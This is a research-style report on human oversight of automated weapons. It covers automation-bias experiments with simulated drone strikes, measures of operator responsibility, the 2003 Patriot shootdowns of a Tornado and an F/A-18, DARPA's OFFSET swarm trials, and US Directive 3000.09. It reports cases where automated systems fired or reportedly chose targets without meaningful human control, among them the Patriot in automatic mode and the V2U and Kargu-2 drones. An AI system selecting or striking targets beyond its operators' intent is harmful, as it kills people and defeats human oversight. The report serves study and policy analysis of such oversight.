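*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an occasional paper from the Australian army's research center, supports this reading. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without an AI system that interpreted what they saw. In simple situations where they trusted their own eyes, the system did not significantly influence their choices.

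Military training may also reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference. The course director had also invited 529 cadets, of whom fewer than half volunteered, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than their classmates.

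### Feeling responsible

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of human interaction with artificial agents, defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists can ask people about it directly or measure it through time perception. In the second method, a person presses a key, something happens shortly afterwards, and the person estimates the interval. People tend to judge the interval to be shorter when they feel that they caused the event. In *Only giving orders?*, participants gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed an order, which suggests that obedience weakens the sense of agency. Both a commander's orders and an artificial agent's help may affect a drone operator's sense of agency.

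In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels studied how responsible people felt for their decisions in simulated drone strikes. They asked 36 cadets and officers to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In the clear cases, there was either no risk to civilians and infrastructure or no justification for an attack. In the moral cases, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or four seconds to decide, and in some blocks an AI system made a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 to 100.

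Average felt responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it (p = 0.002). It was also lower with four seconds than with 15 (70.8 versus 73.3, p = 0.01), and the loss was somewhat greater in the moral cases. These changes are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. But the direction matches the group's earlier article on AI behavior and moral decisions, which Salatino and colleagues cite for the finding that people feel less responsible when they work with AI.

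They also see the effect of time pressure as evidence that hurried people rely too much on automation. The ratings cannot establish that, since people may feel less responsible for a decision simply because it was rushed. They report only one effect on the decisions themselves, that of the type of case. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that justified an attack, 60% of the moral ones and 2% of those that called for restraint.

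A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested overreliance more directly by making some of the AI system's recommendations obviously wrong. Cadets and officers, again playing drone operators, were more likely to make the wrong choice when the system recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They again felt less responsible when they worked with AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to adjust that feeling when the system gave bad advice. An operator may therefore feel less responsible until they notice an error by the agent, so their sense of responsibility would offer little protection against errors that are hard to notice.

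The experiments in Brussels used advice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to consent. In the study, 274 people each watched ten videos from a delivery drone. Something went wrong in each video, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. An AI system grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the available actions. Those with only one action left could therefore only approve the system's choice or do nothing, much as in consent mode.

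That group made better and faster decisions than the others, because the system always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. They also felt less responsible for the crash that ended the tenth video, less able to have caused it and less knowledgeable about the situation. Participants with two, four or six actions felt about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", such as a rejection button that can't resolve the emergency. Participants rejected all actions in fewer than 2% of cases.

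Every action in the tenth video led to a crash, but participants did not know this. Those with six options felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, although they had no more power to prevent it. Their feeling followed the choice they appeared to have, not their actual influence. Participants in the Swedish thesis similarly felt somewhat responsible for a vehicle they could not control. A manufacturer could therefore make operators feel more responsible by adding options that don't help them prevent a crash.

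The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants considered the system's developer to be. If an operator feels less responsible and nobody else feels more responsible, the team may lose a safeguard. The study can't show whether this happens, because it collected no answers from developers.

### Whether blame should follow the share

The most serious objection to basing blame on causal share is that an operator may have had a duty to check. Suppose a wrong strike goes ahead on an agent's recommendation. One operator usually examines the pictures and overrules the agent 10% of the time, but missed this mistake. Another has approved everything for months without looking. The first operator's share is 0.47 and the second's is 0. If blame followed the share, the negligent operator would escape it, and every operator could reduce their liability by paying less attention.

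*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* illustrates the difference between causing harm and being morally responsible for it with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child is not morally responsible, because a small child can't act on moral principles. We might instead blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise, since people can deserve blame for failing in a duty. On this view, an operator who had to check each strike and didn't is to blame, even if the agent chose the target.

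A different way of measuring causal responsibility also favors the objection. Douer and Meyer describe a model that looks at a single event and asks whether a person's action was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. The person's responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the action pivotal. If a strike needs an operator's approval, the approval is pivotal, N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. The same is true of an operator who had a working veto and did not use it. If either of two officers could approve the strike alone and both did, neither approval was pivotal, and each officer has a responsibility of 1/2. The operator who approves everything unseen therefore scores 0 on one measure and 1 on the other, since one averages over many decisions and the other asks what would have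 happened in this case.

Douer and Meyer consider the pivotal model of limited use for design because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. An investigator knows both. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the information-based approach to investigations by adding three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

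Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which an operator must answer, from causal responsibility, so an operator with a small share in a decision may still have duties. They are concerned about cases where the two do not match. An organization may assign someone the job of preventing wrong strikes without giving them the authority, information or time to do it. If something goes wrong, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure of the whole system. The operator may also blame themselves for something they could hardly have prevented.

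One reply is that duties should match what a person can influence. Faas and colleagues give two conditions for moral responsibility that help make this precise. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. A duty to check is fair only if someone who performed it conscientiously could have met both conditions. What the operator did should therefore be compared with what a diligent operator could have done in the same position.

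Suppose an agent labels equal numbers of enemy and friendly vehicles and gets 10% of each wrong. In one crew, the operator has 15 seconds per label and a second camera. A diligent operator there would correct 80% of the mistakes without spoiling any correct labels, which changes 8% of the labels and gives a share of 0.40. In another crew, the operator has four seconds and only the agent's picture. A diligent operator there would correct only 10% of the mistakes, for a share of 0.08. If the operators in both crews approve every label without checking, both have a share of 0. But the operator with 15 seconds could have done far more, while the one with four seconds could have changed little. In the second crew, more of the blame should therefore go to the designer who set the pace or the commander who accepted it.

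The reply is convincing, but the share is still a poor measure of what someone can influence. If the agent mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 and a diligent operator would catch every mistake, that operator's share is about 0.01. Yet they could prevent every wrong strike caused by a mislabel, so a duty to check would be fair. A better measure is the probability that a diligent operator would stop an error when one occurs. In the review-rate formula this is r × d, the chance of opening the event times the chance of spotting the mistake. It is 1 for this operator, 0.8 for the crew with 15 seconds and 0.1 for the crew with four seconds.

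The reply also needs a limit, because people can be responsible for their own inability. An operator who could not check a strike because they were asleep can't plead that the check was impossible. Someone who has known for weeks that four seconds is too short might have had a duty to report it, or to stop approving strikes they could not assess. How much a junior operator could achieve by objecting depends on the commander, so even this duty varies with the operator's influence. Investigators of a shootdown, such as one of those involving the Patriot missile system in 2003, would have to establish these facts before comparing how much each person was to blame.

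## The Patriot missile system in 2003

The Patriot, a ground-based air-defense system, is relevant to drone supervision because it is a documented wartime case of people supervising software that could classify a target and fire at it, with about a minute to intervene. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado seems to have approved a launch because the aircraft was mislabeled. The missiles that hit the F/A-18 followed an order that, by one account, was meant only to ready the launchers. Neither loss was simply a failure to veto.

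### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew watches the tracks of aircraft and missiles on a screen. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, which corresponds to consent, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, which corresponds to veto, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

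The crew should make the same checks whether the firing mode is automatic or manual. The software classifies an object, and the crew adds what it knows from other sources, judges whether the object is hostile and applies the rules of engagement, which define when it may fire. In automatic mode, the crew has to finish these checks before the system launches. The US Army's 1987 Patriot manual lists a separate setting for identification, which can also be automatic or manual. A battery could therefore need a person's consent to fire while its software alone identified the target.

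According to Hawley, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army's 1984 guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots engaged Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to direct each step. Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence what the system does.

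The Arms Control Association reported that Patriot crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage short-range missiles. For most of a watch nothing happened, and the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center later described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was flying straight at the battery. An electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile in what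 they believed was self-defense.

The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure, that did not show in the cockpit.

The missing IFF reply misled both the crew and the software. The software treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation of the software's classification was counting the same evidence twice. The battery could have checked a different, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes, and a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

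The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judges that this relay was too slow for the crew to check the track in time. In terms of the review-rate formula, the crew looked at the track but had little chance of spotting the mistake.

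Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the word refers to the battery's missing links with headquarters, not to firing by itself. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic mode. Hawley, however, writes that after the accident Patriots could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that at least some units were already using it. If the crew did authorize the launch, a rule requiring human approval for every shot would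 not have prevented it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This added a crude form of consent to a system that was set to fire unless an operator vetoed the launch.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes what happened next, based on the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported the aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command center accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made all three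 crews more confident. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley's account differs on two important points. First, it attributes the ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference and says no object was there. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

The accounts also differ about the order. Hawley reports that the tactical director at the command center said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which says the center ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording is compatible with Hawley's account,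 but the summary also says the center's staff had to launch quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire.

If Hawley is right, this was a fatal mode error of the kind Ruff and Calhoun describe. The commanders' safeguard failed because the order to prepare also released the weapon. A separate command to fire would have given the director a chance to notice the error.

*Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) sets out the points that Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, made in a later lawsuit, citing a letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region. The director had apparently not called up further data on the target before firing. A "hold fire" order after launch would have made the missiles destroy themselves, but nobody gave one. An airborne radar aircraft was correctly tracking White as friendly, but the Patriot system was not integrated with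 it.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement mode | Not published; the account fits semi-automatic | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Wrong classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What the crew had to go on | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | A missile track and matching reports from two batteries |
| Human action | Crew launched | Director ordered launchers to ready |
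| Time available | About one minute | Not published; short-range missiles allowed roughly 90 seconds |
| Last chance to prevent the loss | Waiting for the track to change | A "hold fire" order |

The F/A-18 therefore involved a missed veto, but only after somebody had released the launchers.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system and its crews shot down two of those aircraft, a fatal mistake on about one sortie in 20,500. The error rate per engagement was much higher. Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, puts the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, or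 two in 11.

The software misclassified only one aircraft in 20,000, but almost one in five engagements was wrong because there were so few real missiles. With only nine genuine missiles, the system and its crews would have had to attack fewer than one friendly sortie in 450,000 to bring the share of wrong engagements below 1%. An operator who hears only the first figure could reasonably but wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly genuine.

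There were probably more false alarms than shootdowns. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The published reports give no full count of false alarms, including those that crews caught, so they do not show how often the crews' checks worked.

### Training and trust

Hawley thinks the Army trusted the automation naively, prepared its crews badly and failed to see how much supervising an automatic system differs from controlling one by hand. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training relied on rote drills, which did little to prepare crews for an ambiguous track. Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the official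 mode.

The official findings support much of this. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track aircraft. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but added that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms, so the fault lay in the Army's standard, which the crew had met.

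The inquiries give more weight than Hawley does to equipment and communications. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of the encrypted IFF system first and weak links between air-defense units second. That emphasis seems right for the Tornado, since even an expert crew would have had little evidence that the track was friendly. Better training might have led the crew to wait, but a working IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification. Hawley's explanation is stronger for the F/A-18, because the director apparently misunderstood what an order would do.

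The Defense Science Board and Hawley also differ on the remedy. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley also wants better training, but doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automatic system, because people are poor at staying alert for rare events and at regaining awareness within seconds, and giving them more authority does not solve that. Hawley would train crews on hard cases so that they learn when to trust the system, and would have developers test designs with skilled operators early enough to change them.

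Hawley had a personal stake because he had warned the Army 11 years earlier, and two accidents cannot prove that his remedies would work. But he reports that even after changes to training and command procedures, similar mistakes occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. This is some evidence that the crews of 2003 were not the only problem.

### Who answered for the deaths

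Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the director seems not to have been formally punished. White's father told reporters he did not hold the operators responsible.

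Commanders were criticized but apparently not punished. A British coroner criticized placing the battery so close to a busy flight path and called the Tornado deaths "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This moved the decision to fire higher up the chain of command, although Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask.

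White's widow sued Raytheon for negligence, claiming that the company knew the Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft. Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that Army operators could have prevented the accident. It also wanted to use the government contractor defense, which protects a manufacturer if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. Judge Richard Stearns accepted that public information could support an initial case against Raytheon. He nevertheless dismissed the suit in 2008, before any ruling on whether the design was defective, because the company could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets.

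Responsibility for procurement was even harder to pin down, because so many people had been involved over so many years that each could blame someone else. The Defense Science Board noted that many exercises had exposed the weakness of the encrypted IFF system, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Hawley's laboratory traced the crews' failings to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders.

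### Was there a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and misleading readings led operators to shut off pumps they needed. Early news coverage focused on human error, although the plant's design and management had also contributed. Elish does not discuss the Patriot, so the 2003 cases are a useful test of how far the idea extends.

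The 2003 Patriot cases only partly support the view that blame falls on operators. The recommended reprimand and Raytheon's defense both blamed operators, as did some of the press. The Register (2004), reporting the British findings, quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops", although the published summary called the crew fully trained. But the same article mentioned a "system error", and the British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The official inquiries mostly spread responsibility among equipment, training, rules and planning.

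The tactical director is also an imperfect example of a person with little control, because the director gave the order that released the launchers and could still have tried to stop the missiles. If the Army's board was right that the available evidence justified trying to stop them, some blame was fair. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits Elish's description much better. They had one minute to decide, one working source of identification and orders to trust it, yet investigators cleared them.

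Elish's claim that the technology escapes blame has more support. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the US Army called the Patriot successful, while expressing regret for the deaths and listing improvements. No court examined the design. This was closer to a gap in accountability than to a crumple zone, because neither the crews nor anyone else took the blame.

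More recently, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the commanding officer's poor situation awareness, along with rushed training and failed equipment.

### From one battery to a drone team

Matching reports from several drones can create the same false confidence as the two batteries' reports of White's aircraft. Suppose each of two drones mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher one time in 100. Both will be wrong about the same truck one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but they could both be wrong almost one time in 100 if they run the same software and see the truck from the same angle. A display that reports "confirmed by two drones" should therefore show whether the second drone used a different sensor or viewpoint.

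A drone team can also have the weakness that Hawley describes in the Patriot if operators don't know what a routine command will lead to. For example, an operator might move an armed drone from "standby" to "ready" without knowing that, in veto mode, it will then attack unless the operator vetoes it. The interface should show what will happen if the operator does nothing, and releasing a weapon should require its own command.

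Drone operators often have more time to decide than a Patriot crew does. A ballistic missile arrives within a minute or two, while a parked vehicle may stay put for hours. A drone can also circle and look again, as the drones in the 30-second veto experiment did when they received no command to fire. Holding fire is also less dangerous in many drone missions. A Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real, but an operator who waits to strike a parked vehicle usually risks only losing the target. The two situations are more alike when drones are protecting troops under attack, or when the target is another drone heading for them.

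Another difference is that the Patriot crews had symbols and tracks derived from radar, whereas a drone operator may have video that shows what the object is. Clear video gives the operator a better chance of catching a wrong label, provided there is time to watch it.

The Patriot cases provide little evidence of how many drones one person can supervise. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to judge only one track, and the minute it had was too short to find out that the system had mislabelled it. The published accounts of the F/A-18 do not mention a queue of other targets. An operator with four drones might face several such decisions at once, each with a different view and different rules.

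## Drone swarms in the field and the rules for their operators

In November 2021, one person supervised about 100 real and simulated drones and ground robots in a mock town on a US Army base, and was overloaded for only a small part of the time. The robots carried no weapons and recognized their targets by reading printed tags, so the exercise mostly shows how far a person can delegate moving the robots and assigning their tasks. Much less is public about who decides to fire when drones are used in current wars. US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by what happens when the operator does nothing.

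### The OFFSET exercises

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran six field exercises in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise from the perspective of a team led by Raytheon BBN. The team's swarm of small ground robots and off-the-shelf drones had to search a town, locate a high-value target and secure it. The person in charge was called the swarm commander but did an operator's job.

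The operator sat indoors, out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, divided into phases, and the operator started a phase by triggering a signal, drawn as a red button under a raised cover. The operator could also order a "tactic" at any time, such as surveying a building. Software called the dispatcher then usually picked the vehicles based on their equipment and distance from the building. The vehicles planned their own routes, avoided obstacles, replaced one another when batteries ran low and flew home when finished. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the operator to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

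Phases that began only on the operator's signal ran by consent, in the broad sense that the operator approved a plan for the whole team. The vehicles then moved without further approval. The operator could stop a tactic, recall a vehicle or nudge one that was stuck, which is on-the-loop supervision.

Recognizing targets was far easier than it is in war. DARPA used printed tags to stand for hostile fighters, civilians and explosive devices. A vehicle's camera read the tag, the software looked it up in a table, and the match triggered the vehicle's assigned response. Disabling an enemy meant exchanging a Bluetooth signal. Nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer, the kind of check that the experiments with soldiers and tank pictures were designed to test.

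### Thirty-one minutes of overload

An algorithm estimated each operator's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. Neural networks used heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking load separately. The algorithm combined these estimates with a figure for visual load, giving each equal weight. A result of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the operators also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

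Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The overload estimates made up 3.1% of the total, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The published figure of 3.2% appears to come from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

The overload came in clusters. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once. Many blocked one another near the launch area, and the operator had to write new tactics to clear them. In those first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken spell came shortly afterwards and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, as the operator tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. If armed drones had been announcing strikes with the 30-second veto window of the MIT simulation,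 seven consecutive windows could have opened and closed in that time.

The 3.1% is a rough figure. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task for visual load. The estimate could not rise when the operator had too much to look at, and one of the two operators thought vision contributed more to the workload than anything else. The fixed value also made underload harder to detect. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress probably made some estimates too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing rate. At 10:43 on 16 November, the algorithm put the workload at 60.6, while the operator's ratings came to 39. Either could be wrong, though the Dutch naval officers had also reported a comfortable workload while leaving work undone.

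Adams and colleagues answer the question in their paper's title with "Yes!". The two operators were developers who had worked on the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so the answer applies to experts. It also depends on who is counted, because other people changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones that the mock enemy had disabled. Both operators worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles.

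*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided its people into five roles. Its swarm commander set the objectives and revised the plan but did not command the swarm directly. A separate operator followed the situation, reported intelligence and recommended tactics. This division needs more people, but it leaves somebody free to question a target while the operator deals with drones blocking one another.

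### What people approve in drones now in use

Public accounts of current weapons rarely distinguish between flying, allocating tasks, choosing targets and firing. The table separates them as far as Just Security's survey allows and includes the OFFSET swarm for comparison.

| System | Navigation | Task allocation | Target selection | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET swarm | Vehicles | Operator chose the task, software usually chose the vehicles | Software read tags | No weapons |
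| Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb | Pilot, with software able to correct the path | Not described | Operator chose the target group, software could identify and rank targets | Drone detonated on impact |
| Altius 600 and 700 (United States) | Drone | Drones can coordinate among themselves | Drone finds a possible target | Operator engages or aborts |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (United States) | Mostly the operator, until the final dive | Not described | Operator | Drone pursues the chosen target |
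| V2U (Russia) | Drone | Not described | Drone | Drone |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey), as used in Libya | Disputed | Not described | Disputed | Disputed |

Only the Altius entry supports the name of a mode, which is consent if the chief executive's description is accurate.

Operation Spiderweb was a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its radio link, it could still adjust its flight, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. An operator who selected a row of parked bombers just before the link failed would have consented to an attack on the row, but not to the choice of bomber, which the software might have made. Nothing in the account suggests that one pilot controlled several drones, so the operation is poor evidence of how many a person can supervise.

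The V2U, a Russian drone that loiters and then dives on its target, is at the other extreme. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, which would mean that no one has even a veto. That description comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and outsiders can do little to check it.

The Kargu-2 shows why it may not be possible to tell from the hardware alone which mode a drone was operating in. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator fully performs precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been choosing its own targets. STM disputes this. An investigator would need to know how the drone was set on the day, and would be unlikely to learn that from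 the sales brochure or the wreckage.

The U.S. military's organization is also changing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A Senate committee had already recommended a robotics command responsible for joint training and doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That doctrine would be a natural place for common rules on when a drone team may switch from consent to veto.

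### Three categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the formal title of Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on these weapons. It distinguishes three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
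- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

Whatever the category, the people who command or operate the weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, a phrase the directive does not define. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. The phrase does not require constant control, so a commander might exercise that judgment hours before a strike, by choosing the area, period and kinds of target, and leave each engagement to the machine.

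Beyond the general duty of appropriate care, the directive assigns specific duties to particular people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must have and use training and doctrine that explain what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Designers must build an interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot command that readied a launcher and could thereby fire it would be hard to defend under this standard.

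Testers have to establish that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They also have to check that it completes an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and that it stops or asks the operator again if it cannot. This second check addresses a weakness of the drone planner OPS-USERS, in which an approval had no obvious end. For example, if an operator approves an attack on a truck within one valley for the next ten minutes, the drone should not follow the truck into a town half an hour later.

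None of these duties sets a minimum length for a veto window, a maximum number of drones per operator or a share of errors the operator must be able to catch. A team with a well-trained operator and a clear display could therefore still send more strike notices than anyone could read.

The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to manage reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new text does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. Legislative text collected by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary of defense to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon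 and the expected duration.

### Where consent and veto fall

The directive's categories depend mainly on who selected the target. The modes depend on the default at the moment of firing. Combining the two gives six cases:

| At the moment of firing | A person selected the target | Software selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: nothing happens without approval | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if the approval counts as selecting the target |
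| Veto: the weapon fires unless someone stops it | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Nobody can intervene | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

Consent for each strike thus fits the semi-autonomous category, but a veto may fit it too. In the MIT simulation, commanders had put every target on a list before the drones fired at them automatically. A real weapon built that way would arguably be semi-autonomous, because it would engage only targets that people had selected. Yet under the veto, drones still struck targets that a commander had withdrawn a minute or two earlier, because they were acting on a human selection that was out of date.

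In the right-hand column, if software proposes a vehicle and the operator approves it in two seconds, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous only because the approval is treated as a selection. By Douer and Meyer's measure, an operator who approved every proposal would have a causal share of 0.

The semi-autonomous label also covers weapons sent against a target group, and a broader group leaves more of the choice to the agent. The directive's examples are bounded, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, reconnaissance had found the formation 20 minutes before the brigade launched the swarm. The article argues that broad descriptions such as "any armored vehicle" are probably too loose, but the directive does not specify exactly how narrowly an operator must define a group.

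The label helps determine whether a weapon needs special review. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they target equipment such as missiles to defend staffed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text extended this exemption to the defense of deployed drones. A drone team whose operator holds a veto might therefore avoid the special review if it shot down incoming drones, but would need it if it hunted tanks. The distinction is reasonable on timing, since a defender may have seconds to act and a hunter can usually wait. However, the system that shot down the F/A-18 over Iraq was in this same defensive role.

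### The update ordered in 2026

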